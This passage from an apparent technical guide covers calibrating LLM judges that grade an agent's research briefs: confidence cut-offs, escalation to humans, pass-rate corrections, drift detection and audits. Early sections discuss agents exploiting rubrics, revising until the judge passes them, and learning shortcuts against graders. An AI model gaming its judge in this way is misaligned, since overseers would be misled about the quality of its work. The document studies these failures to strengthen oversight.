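All these rates depend on which model checks the answers. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the exploitation rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT model. People agreed with the original checker on 38 of 40 answers, but that sample is too small to show which rate is closest to the truth.

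The "coverage" criterion could fail this kind of test. It requires a dollar range for construction costs, even when no reliable source gives one. An honest brief would then fail, which gives the agent a reason to include a doubtful figure. The criterion should accept a statement that the agent searched and found no reliable figure. The team also needs to run tests on assignments that do have an answer, as Qin and colleagues do with 48 control tasks, or the agent may learn to give up too easily.

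### From training to revision

If an agent only revises its briefs, its underlying model doesn't change, so a shortcut it finds in one brief doesn't automatically carry over to the next. By contrast, the models that Wang and colleagues trained adopted a shortcut as a habit after 68 to 478 training steps. The team running the agent can still recreate some of training's pressure towards shortcuts by rewriting the agent's instructions whenever the pass rate drops, or by letting the agent keep notes on what satisfied the judge.

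The judge and rubric have the same weaknesses whether or not the agent trains on them. Qin and colleagues' attacker had no special training and could exploit rubrics just by reading them, but it was told to seek a high score regardless of honesty. An agent writing briefs wouldn't normally have that instruction, but it gets several attempts and a written explanation of each failure. The judge may also share the agent's blind spots if both are the same model. None of these five studies measures the net effect of these differences, because none has people grade the first and final drafts of an agent that revises against a calibrated rubric.

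Some remedies work better in training than in deciding whether to accept finished work. If the judge ignored half of the criteria at each check, it would miss the fault in half of the briefs that had only one, so it should apply the full rubric every time. The team can add a final check by a different judge and never show its objections to the agent, so that the agent can't keep revising until the objections stop.

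The team also needs human grades for briefs that passed after revision, kept separate from grades for those that passed at once. In the example with 1,000 briefs, about 144 pass on the second or third check, and 9% of them are bad. A random sample of 59 would almost certainly include a bad brief, and one person could grade it in about 30 hours. If all 59 were good, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the briefs that pass after revision are bad.

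## Accepting confident verdicts and sending the rest to a person

The judge in the running example passed 170 of the 200 briefs in the calibration set, and 20 of those 170 were bad. The team can deliver the passed briefs the judge is highly confident about and have a person read the rest. If the judge was highly confident about 110 of the 170, a person would read the other 60.

| Briefs the judge passed | Number | Bad | Share that are bad |
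|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 110 | 3 | 3% |
| Lower confidence | 60 | 17 | 28% |
| All | 170 | 20 | 12% |

At 1,000 briefs a week, 550 would go straight out, 15 of them bad, and people would read 300, which would take 150 hours instead of the 500 needed to read them all. With the costs used earlier ($20 for a review, $500 for a bad brief and $4 for an unnecessary attempt), the week would cost $13,700, compared with $20,000 for reviewing every brief and about $50,000 for trusting every pass. These figures assume that human reviewers miss nothing.

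The saving depends on the judge being less confident about the bad briefs than about the good ones. If the 20 bad briefs were spread evenly over the 170, about 13 of them would be among the 110, and the team would gain almost nothing.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the judge how sure it is. Software can also read the probability that the model assigned to "met" rather than "unmet". A third way is to run the judge several times and count how often it gives the same verdict, but a judge can repeat its mistakes very consistently, as Im's did.

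*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested stated confidence and label probabilities as measures of a judge's confidence. When GPT-4-turbo chose the better of two chatbot answers, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 72% of the time. By either measure, its confidence differed from its actual agreement rate by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. Stated confidence also barely helped to find the errors, since a verdict that people agreed with had higher confidence than one they disagreed with only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *SCOPE* (2026), another method for accepting only some of a judge's verdicts, starts from the same observation that judges often report high confidence when they are wrong.

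A judge may be about as accurate as one human annotator and still overestimate how many other people would agree with it. Jung and colleagues therefore simulate several annotators. They take five people, put five of each person's past choices into the judge's instructions, and run the judge once for each person. The confidence is the average probability of the winning answer:

confidence = highest value, over the possible answers, of (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅) / 5

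Here p₁ is the probability the judge assigns to an answer after seeing the first person's choices, and so on. This reduced the average gap from 22 to 10 percentage points. When a correct verdict was compared with an incorrect one, the correct one now had the higher confidence 72% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the people's choices with random ones, the gap was still only 11 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from varying the examples, so a team with only one grader per brief could get much of it too.

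When the team chooses a cut-off, it matters most that briefs more likely to be misjudged get lower confidence figures. It matters less whether verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, because the team can use the graded briefs to set the cut-off. A brief must meet all six criteria, so the team could use the lowest of the six confidence figures for the whole brief.

### From a tolerated error rate to a cut-off

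Jung and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing the cut-off. Applied to the briefs, it has five steps:

1. The team chooses the largest share of bad briefs it will tolerate among those it accepts, α, and the risk it will take of exceeding that share, δ. Suppose α is 8% and δ is 5%.
2. It lists the cut-offs to try, from the strictest to the most lenient.
3. For each cut-off, it counts the accepted briefs, n, and the bad ones among them, k. It then finds the upper bound, which is the largest true rate R at which a sample of n briefs would still have a probability of at least δ of containing k or fewer bad ones.
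4. It moves down the list for as long as the upper bound is no higher than α, and keeps the last cut-off that passed.
5. Briefs below the cut-off go to a stronger judge, which has its own cut-off, or to a person.

The table shows how this might go for the 170 briefs.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Briefs accepted | Bad | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |
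| 0.95 | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| 0.90 | 110 | 3 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.85 | 130 | 7 | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 170 | 20 | 11.8% | 16.6% |

The team stops at 0.90 because at 0.85 the true rate could easily be above 8%, even though the observed rate is still below it. The strictest cut-off must also accept at least 36 briefs, because with fewer the upper bound stays above 8% even if none of them are bad. A team that started with a cut-off accepting only ten would have to stop at once.

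Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on choices between two summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people and δ set to 10%. They randomly split the data 1,000 times, each time using 500 human-graded cases to choose the cut-offs and the rest to check them.

| Method | Cases accepted | Trials that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4 verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
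| Choose GPT-4's cut-off from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Use the upper bound, with three judges in turn | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Relying on the observed rate failed about half the time. Relying on the upper bound met the guarantee but left 44% of the cases without a verdict. The three judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the two cheaper models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, made more than half of the accepted verdicts.

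Whether the three-judge system saves money depends on how it calculates confidence. On a set of real chatbot conversations, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case when it simulated five annotators. With one simulated annotator, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 alone and accepted 60.9% of cases, compared with 63.2% with five.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the accepted briefs as a group. A particular brief may have more than an 8% chance of being bad, and one type of assignment could have a much higher rate of bad briefs than the others. The human graders define what counts as bad, so the guarantee doesn't cover faults that they all overlook.

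New briefs must resemble the graded ones, including in the proportion that are bad. If 40% of the agent's briefs were bad instead of 20%, the share of bad briefs among those accepted would rise from 2.7% to 7.0%, even if the judge's chances of being confident about a good brief and about a bad one stayed the same. For the same reason, briefs that pass after revision need their own cut-off.

Jung and colleagues also tested the procedure on cases that differed from the graded ones, choosing the cut-offs using answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from other chatbots. The system still met its target in more than 90% of trials, though it accepted slightly fewer cases. Switching chatbots is a milder change than having an agent revise its work to satisfy the judge.

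The cases that the judges left undecided were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer in those cases, compared with 90.2% in the cases the judges decided. If the same is true of briefs, one reader's verdict will be unreliable on many of the 60 that go to a person, and the team may need a second reader for some of them.

### Training a model to estimate confidence

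Searching for a confidence cut-off works badly if errors don't become rarer as confidence rises. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen whether the confidence score comes from label probabilities or simulated annotators. They trained a small neural network to produce a better score from the judge's label probabilities.

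The network learns from pairs of verdicts, one that people agreed with and one that they didn't. It counts an error if

C(agreed) < C(disagreed) + γ

where C is the confidence it assigns and γ is the margin by which the good verdict should lead. A wide margin separates the verdicts more clearly but is harder to achieve. The training therefore adjusts γ as it goes, with a penalty that grows as the margin shrinks.

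The researchers tested the network in two sequences of three judges, with a target of 85% agreement and δ again set to 10%. The table shows how often each sequence met the target.

| Dataset | Llama 8B, Qwen 72B, GPT-OSS: simulated annotators | Same judges: trained network | Mistral 7B, Llama 70B, GPT-OSS: simulated annotators | Same judges: trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
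| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The network did better in all eight comparisons but reached the promised 90% in only two. Agreement on a test sample can fall below 85% by chance even when the true rate is above it, but chance hardly explains a success rate of 43%. A team that relies on such a guarantee should set aside some graded briefs and check the chosen cut-off on them.

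The network also requires a lot of data and computation for a small team. Jin and colleagues used about 3,000 additional examples for each dataset, 15 times as many as the 200 briefs. Their method, as defined, runs the judge with every combination of each simulated annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, one verdict takes 155 calls.

### Choosing among many drafts

If an agent writes ten drafts of a brief and has the judge pick the best, the judge's confidence is harder to interpret because it divides its probability among all ten. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the procedure in *Trust or Escalate* became less reliable as the number of candidates grew. On the summaries, the procedure's success rate fell from 82% with five candidates to 50% with 20.

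Their method first makes a shortlist. For each human-graded case, it records where the judge ranked the answer that people liked best. If that answer was in the judge's top three in 180 of 199 cases, a shortlist of three will contain people's favourite in at least 90% of new cases, provided they resemble the graded ones. The judge picks an answer from the shortlist only if its lead over the next one exceeds a cut-off, which the team finds with the same kind of upper bound as before. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge or a person.

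If the shortlist misses the favourite at most 10% of the time, and the choice from the shortlist is wrong at most 10% of the time, overall agreement is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. This bound also assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the favourite more often when the judge has a clear lead. The researchers checked this assumption on their data, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

With ten candidates and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method met the 81% target in 95–97% of trials across four datasets and accepted 64–72% of cases. Without a shortlist, the same confidence measure met the target in 72–79% of trials and accepted 50–58% of cases. The method could help the agent choose which draft of a brief to submit, but the best of ten drafts may still contain a misleading quotation, so the chosen draft would need to pass all six criteria.

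### A cheap judge that asks for help

Some newer models are built to return only a verdict and its probability. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a model of this kind from the company TypeSafe. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and usually answers in 0.15 seconds. JEV doesn't explain its verdicts, so an agent whose brief failed would need another judge to find out what to fix.

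The researchers accepted JEV's choice between two answers if its confidence was at least 0.9, and otherwise used GPT-6's choice. They fixed this cut-off before testing it on 1,610 new pairs, 31% of which went to GPT-6. The combined system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. On the harder of the two benchmarks in the test, 65% of the pairs went to GPT-6.

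They also give a rule for choosing the cut-off with about 100 labelled cases. For each case, d is 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The team takes the most lenient cut-off for which

d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where d̄ is the average of d, s its standard deviation and n the number of cases. The combined system may then lose at most two percentage points to the stronger judge, even on a pessimistic estimate. Using the plain average instead gave about a 45% risk of losing more than two points, compared with 5% for this rule.

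In a live test on 570 pairs of a new kind, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time. The rule set strict cut-offs, which sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% but saved only a quarter of the cost. A cheap judge with useful confidence figures can therefore maintain accuracy on unfamiliar work, though the savings may be small.

JEV's confidence was less reliable when the worse answer was written more elaborately. Of its verdicts with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, 17% were wrong on such pairs, compared with 5% on pairs written in the same style. Its confidence was useless when the judges had to find false claims in general prose without reference material. On that task, JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and GPT-5.4 did little better. This is another reason to give the judge the cited pages when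 it checks the "quotations support" criterion. High confidence doesn't justify skipping the human reader when a criterion gives the judge nothing to check against.

### When two judges make the same mistake

Sending a doubtful brief to another model helps only if that model is right where the first one is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, with three fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five models applied the same rubric criteria to work that people had already graded, including essays, chatbot answers and dialogues.

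On 84 of JEV's most confident errors on criteria with several grades, the three language models gave the same wrong grade as JEV in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For the Decider's most confident errors, it was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. Larger models from the same three companies repeated 95% of JEV's errors and 80% of the Decider's.

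As a result, combining the judges added little accuracy. When JEV answered first and passed its doubtful cases to one of the fast models, the pair beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the cut-off chosen on the test data. The main benefit was lower cost. On most datasets, a combination that matched the best language model cost less than half as much.

Some of the shared errors may be defensible verdicts. Where several people had graded the work, they disagreed with each other on 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors. The human graders may also have followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top grade. The researchers didn't add examples to the criteria or revise them against human grades, so calibrating the rubric might have removed some of these errors.

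More reasoning helps on some tasks. On JudgeBench, which includes mathematics, logic and programming, Li, Miao and colleagues found that GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. A stronger model can work out the right answer to a mathematical problem, but not an unwritten rule about which sources the readers of a brief will accept.

The result for the 60 lower-confidence briefs depends on how many of the 17 bad ones the next reviewer catches. The table assumes the reviewer passes all 43 good ones.

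| Who checks the 60 briefs | Bad briefs caught, of 17 | Bad briefs among all those delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 of 170 (12%) |
| A model that repeats most of the judge's errors | 3 | 17 of 167 (10%) |
| A model that repeats few of them | 14 | 6 of 156 (4%) |
| A person who catches every fault | 17 | 3 of 153 (2%) |

The team can find out which kind of model it has by running the second judge on these 60 briefs, which people have already graded, and counting how many of the 17 bad ones the judge catches. The judge's record on all 200 briefs would be misleading because it includes the easy cases that the first judge already gets right. Seventeen bad briefs are too few for a firm answer, though. If the second judge catches 14, its true rate on such briefs could be anywhere from 59% to 94%, so people should keep reading the doubtful briefs until the team has graded more of them.

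## Reporting success rates and rechecking the judge after deployment

Once people stop reading the briefs, the judge's pass rate is the team's only measure of their quality. If the judge passes 800 of a week's 1,000 briefs at the first check, the 80% pass rate usually differs from the share of briefs that are good. It counts the bad briefs the judge passed and leaves out the good ones it failed, and the two are rarely equal in number.

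### Correcting the pass rate

Let θ be the true share of good briefs. The judge passes good briefs at a rate equal to its sensitivity and bad briefs at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

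The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.94 (150/160) and a specificity of 0.50. If it passes 80% of briefs, the corrected success rate is 0.30 / 0.4375, or about 69%. The stricter judge, which catches 95% of bad briefs but also fails more than a quarter of the good ones, would pass only 51% of the same briefs, and the formula would again give about 69%. Without the correction, two teams using these judges could report 80% and 51% for identical work.

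The direction of the bias depends on the agent's true success rate. The example judge overstates that rate when it is below 89% and understates it when it is above. For example, if every brief were good, the judge would pass only 94% of them.

The team should apply the formula to the pass rate at the first check, because it measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on first drafts. The pass rate after revision will be higher, partly because the agent keeps changing a brief until the judge passes it.

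### Uncertainty from the calibration set

The corrected 69% relies on three measured numbers, each of which could be off. If the judge's observed pass rate p comes from n briefs, its sensitivity q₁ from m₁ good briefs and its specificity q₀ from m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Only the first term shrinks as the judge grades more briefs. The other two depend on the calibration set, which in the example has only 40 bad briefs and 160 good ones. The table shows how the 95% interval changes when a team leaves these terms out. The last row includes the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend.

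| How the team calculates the interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| No correction | 78% to 82% |
| Corrected, with sensitivity and specificity treated as exact | 63% to 74% |
| Corrected, with the calibration set's uncertainty included | 54% to 82% |

Grading an unlimited number of briefs with the judge would narrow the last interval only to 56–81%. The 40 bad briefs account for about 60% of the variance, so adding more bad briefs to the calibration set would narrow the interval most. With 100 good and 100 bad briefs in that set, the interval would be about 24 points wide instead of 27. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot sample, with about ten briefs of each kind, and using the judge's error rates on it to choose the split between good and bad briefs.

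One simulation used a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, with 200 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true success rate, while the corrected one contained it about 95% of the time.

However, the corrected estimate can still be less precise than one from human grades alone. If people graded 200 random briefs from this week and passed 69%, the interval would be 62–75%, less than half as wide as the one from the judge and 200 calibration labels. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge gives a more precise estimate for the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and even then the success rate has to be fairly close to 50%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena's comparisons of chatbot answers, though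 one did on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. The judge has an advantage when the team can reuse the same calibration labels each week, which is safe only while the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct the pass rate doesn't use sensitivity and specificity at all. People grade a random sample of the current briefs, and the team measures how far the judge's pass rate on that sample is from theirs:

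estimate = judge's pass rate on the ungraded briefs + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate on the graded briefs)

Prediction-powered inference estimates the success rate by correcting the judge's pass rate with a sample that people also grade. Suppose people grade 100 of a week's 1,000 briefs and pass 70, while the judge passes 82 of the same 100. If the judge passes 80% of the other 900, the estimated success rate is 80% + (70% − 82%), or 68%.

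A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the ungraded briefs − judge's pass rate on the graded briefs)

The team chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. If the judge's verdicts barely correlate with the human grades, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades.

The human grades used for prediction-powered inference should be recent. In the original calibration set, people passed 80% of briefs and the judge passed 85%. This week the judge passed 80%, so a team that subtracted the original five-point gap would report 75%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the correct figure is 69%, because the agent now writes more bad briefs and the judge passes half of them, which widens the gap. Lee and colleagues compared the two corrections in a simulation,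 and only the one based on sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased when the share of good work changed.

### Comparing two agents

The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. The example judge has a J of 0.44, so a one-percentage-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a 2.3-point error in the corrected rate. At a J of 0.1, the same error would become ten points.

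*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how this affects comparisons. Suppose the team replaces its agent with a new model whose briefs are no better but have subtler faults, so the judge catches 40% of the bad ones instead of 50%. The judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 83%. If the team corrects both figures with the old specificity of 50%, the true rate seems to rise from 69% to 76%, so the correction more than doubles a difference that isn't real.

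Fiedler found a worse case in MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
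| Correction formula, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, a separate calibration for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate calibration for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With a shared calibration, the correction makes the weaker model look far better than the stronger one, and the interval wrongly suggests that this result is certain. Calibrating separately for each model removes the false certainty but gives an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identifies the better model, but its interval misses the true difference.

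Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with its own interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing a calibration, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On the mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. The formula with a shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

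### How many human labels a judge can save

A team that keeps grading current briefs will hope that the judge lets it manage with very few human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on this saving. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and people's, the judge can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

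labels, however many briefs it grades. The result covers every unbiased method that combines a random sample of human labels with the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts, including prediction-powered inference. The correlation for the 200 briefs is 0.49, so 100 human labels could do the work of at most 132.

The second part of their result is that a judge no better than the model it judges can save at most half of the human labels. This holds when the judge agrees with people on at least half of the cases, but no more often than the model succeeds, because ρ² is then at most one half.

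For example, suppose the agent writes 100 briefs, 80 of them good, and the judge grades 20 of the 100 wrongly. Even if the judge fails all 20 bad briefs, it must also fail 20 good ones, so only half of its fails are correct.

The limit matters for self-evaluation because the judge is often the same model as the agent. If judging a brief were as hard as writing a good one, the judge would have no advantage. The judge also has to be more accurate as the agent improves. When 95% of the briefs are good, the judge has to agree with people more than 95% of the time to reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

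The limit on label savings is higher when judging is much easier than writing. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could reduce the labels needed by up to a factor of four. Most of the rubric for the briefs is designed to use this advantage, since opening a cited page and checking a passage is easier than finding the right source, but "Synthesis" offers much less of an advantage.

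In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings of more than half were rare. With pass-or-fail verdicts, they appeared only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a pass-or-fail verdict increased the savings slightly. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which model is the judge.

The result applies to estimating a success rate, so a good judge can still accept thousands of briefs without a person reading them. But the team can't replace its regular human checks with more grading by the same judge.

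### When the judge changes

Everything so far assumes that the judge's error rates haven't changed since they were measured. The most obvious reason they might change is a new version of the judge model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score up to 300 machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions.

| Judge | Change in the average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
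|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each one, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so a person reading its explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. It could also still tell good code from bad. Three upgrades are too few to establish what new versions usually do, but they disprove the common assumption that a newer judge is simply stricter.

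Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version of the judge with about 200 calls on work of known quality. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the work differently, the team has to rescore everything. If only the average has moved, adjusting the scores is enough. Zhang and Yang settled the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, though the procedure also gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

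The team can run the new judge on the 200 briefs that people have already graded, which requires no new labels. It should then recalculate the false-pass rate and compare it with the limit. A similar overall pass rate isn't enough, because the new judge may pass different briefs.

The provider may also change the judge model without telling anyone. If the pass rate then falls from 80% to 72%, the team can't tell whether the agent is getting worse or the judge is getting stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed group of human-labeled outputs that the current judge regrades regularly. The anchors never change, so a shift in their grades must come from the judge. If the pass rate on new briefs falls while the anchor grades hold steady, the cause is the agent or the briefs.

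An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but repeating it on the anchors after every new result makes a false alarm much more likely. In Li's experiment, this practice raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's method tests whether the judge has changed by keeping a running product that starts at 1. Each regraded anchor multiplies the product by a factor, which is above 1 if the gap between the judge's grade and the human label has moved in the suspected direction and below 1 if it has moved the other way. If the judge hasn't changed, the factors average 1 and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can check it as often as it likes. With six criteria and two directions to watch, there are 12 products, and the alarm goes off when any of them reaches 12/0.05, or 240.

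The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, which also lowered the scores of new work, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset.

The judge opens live web pages when it grades briefs, so if a page cited in an anchor brief disappears, the judge would have good reason to fail that brief. The team needs to save copies of the cited pages and have the judge read those copies whenever it regrades the anchors.

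### When the work or the standard changes

A fixed judge can also lose agreement with people because the cases it evaluates have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. For example, if the agent starts writing briefs on drug trials, the judge may have to decide for the first time whether a quotation about one group of patients supports a claim about all the patients. Anchors from the old assignments can't reveal this problem, so the team needs human grades on the new ones.

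*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that checks for drift every week. People grade about 300 of its recommendation explanations, including some that the judge passed at once, some it passed after revision, and some it rejected. The sample gives extra weight to newer items in the catalogue. If agreement between the judge and the human graders falls too far, the team revises the rubric, and a person reviews the new version before it goes into use. The team keeps the old version in case it has to switch back.

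During a large online test, the judge's agreement with human graders stayed within the normal range for human raters every week. Yet reviewers repeatedly found kinds of failure that called for changes to the rubric and didn't necessarily show up in the agreement scores. The judge and the graders can agree perfectly on every criterion even when the work has a fault that no criterion covers.

Human standards also change, as they did for the graders who revised their criteria while grading. If clients start to require figures less than a year old, some briefs that people once passed should now fail. The old labels, including those on the anchors, are then out of date, and people have to regrade the briefs before the team measures the judge again.

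### Rubrics that fall behind the agent

As an agent improves, it stops making some of the mistakes its rubric was written to catch. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that improve by rewriting their own harness, the software around the model, including its instructions, tools and memory. A rubric showed which weaknesses to fix next. The table gives the average success rate of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on new tasks in five fields.

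| How the agent improved its harness | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No changes to the harness | 44.2% |
| With no rubric | 45.8% |
| With the first rubric, kept fixed | 44.4% |
| With a rubric that changed each round | 53.7% |

The changing rubric was clearly better than the fixed one. The evidence that a fixed rubric is worse than none is weaker. The fixed rubric did better than no rubric in three of the five fields, and its lower average comes from large losses in the other two, knowledge work and writing code. In knowledge work, success fell from 44% to 34%, a difference of five tasks out of 50. The fixed criteria in that field also covered fewer of the agent's current failures as the rounds went on.

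The system finds new criteria by looking for patterns in failed runs. A judge that doesn't know whether a run succeeded then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. The system rejects a new criterion that rarely applies, that no failed run violates, or that nearly every run violates, including successful ones. For the rest, it measures, among other things,

discrimination = violation rate in failed runs − violation rate in successful runs

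Suppose the judge finds that 30% of bad briefs and 3% of good ones violate "quotations support", counting only briefs to which the criterion applies. The criterion's discrimination, the difference between those rates, is 27 points. Once the agent learns to test every link, no brief violates "sources open", so that criterion's discrimination is zero. Chen and colleagues' system makes a criterion dormant if its violation rate stays below 5% for three rounds, and brings it back if the rate reaches 15%.

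In one series of rounds, the first criterion was whether the agent had run the scripts it wrote. By the fourth round, the agent had to confirm that the output file existed and had the right name, and by the fifth, it had to check the name with code.

This is a good way to decide what an agent should work on next, but a rubric for accepting work still needs its criteria for rare, serious faults. The team could keep a changing list of criteria for improving the agent and a calibrated list for accepting briefs, and add a criterion to the second list only after testing it.

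An updated rubric also needs to be checked against something outside itself. Chen and colleagues use the benchmark's own test of task success, and accept a change to the harness only if it raises the success rate on separate validation tasks by more than five points. Research briefs have no such test, so people's overall verdicts have to take its place. A new criterion should come from a fault that a grader found, violations of it should be more common in briefs that people fail, and the revised rubric should pass a new held-out test. If a model instead wrote new criteria from the judge's own verdicts, the rubric and the agent could fit each other better every month while the briefs became less useful to readers.

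### Auditing passed briefs

Regular human checks can be small. Each week the team picks a random sample of the passed briefs for people to grade. The arithmetic is the same as for the held-out test. If 5% of the passed briefs were bad, a random sample of 59 would contain no bad ones only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59). So if the graders find no bad briefs among 59, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the passed briefs are bad.

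| Share of bad passes to rule out | Audits needed, with no bad brief | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 |
| 5% | 59 | 30 |
| 2% | 149 | 75 |
| 1% | 299 | 150 |

For small shares, the number of audits is roughly 3 divided by the share.

An audit that allows no bad briefs will often fail a satisfactory system. If 2% of passed briefs are bad, an audit of 59 has only a 30% chance of finding none. The team can support the same 5% limit by auditing more briefs and allowing one bad brief in a sample of 93, two in 124 or four in 181. With a sample of 181, the system with 2% bad passes would succeed 70% of the time. The team has to choose the sample size beforehand, because adding briefs until the result looks good would make the stated confidence false. It shouldn't report only its best week for the same reason. If the team audits 59 briefs each week, a system with exactly 5% bad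 passes has about a 63% chance of at least one clean audit in 20 weeks.

The auditors shouldn't see the judge's verdict. Including some rejected briefs in the audit helps hide it. It also lets the team see how many good briefs the judge is failing, which an audit of passed briefs alone can't show.

Auditing both passed and rejected briefs gives another estimate of the success rate. If the judge passes 80% of the briefs, and auditors find that 80% of the passed ones and 21% of the rejected ones are good, the estimated success rate is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.21, or about 68%. Unlike the correction formula, this calculation doesn't require the judge's error rates to match those in the calibration set.

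The sample must be random within each group. Briefs that clients complained about are useful for finding new faults, but including them in the sample would exaggerate the share of bad passes. If the team audits only 15 briefs a week, it needs four weeks to reach 59, and a fault that appeared in the judge in the last week will affect only a quarter of the sample.

### Events that call for a new calibration

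Some changes require only another run of the judge, while others require people to grade again.

| Event | What the team needs to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, settings, tools or instructions change | Run the new judge on the existing human-graded briefs |
| The judge's grades on the anchors shift | Do the same, and find out what the provider changed |
| The agent's model, instructions or tools change | Have people grade new briefs from the changed agent |
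| The agent receives a new kind of assignment or source | Have people grade briefs of that kind |
| The graders or the readers change their standard | Regrade the old briefs, then measure the judge again |
| The team changes the rubric | Test it on new held-out briefs |
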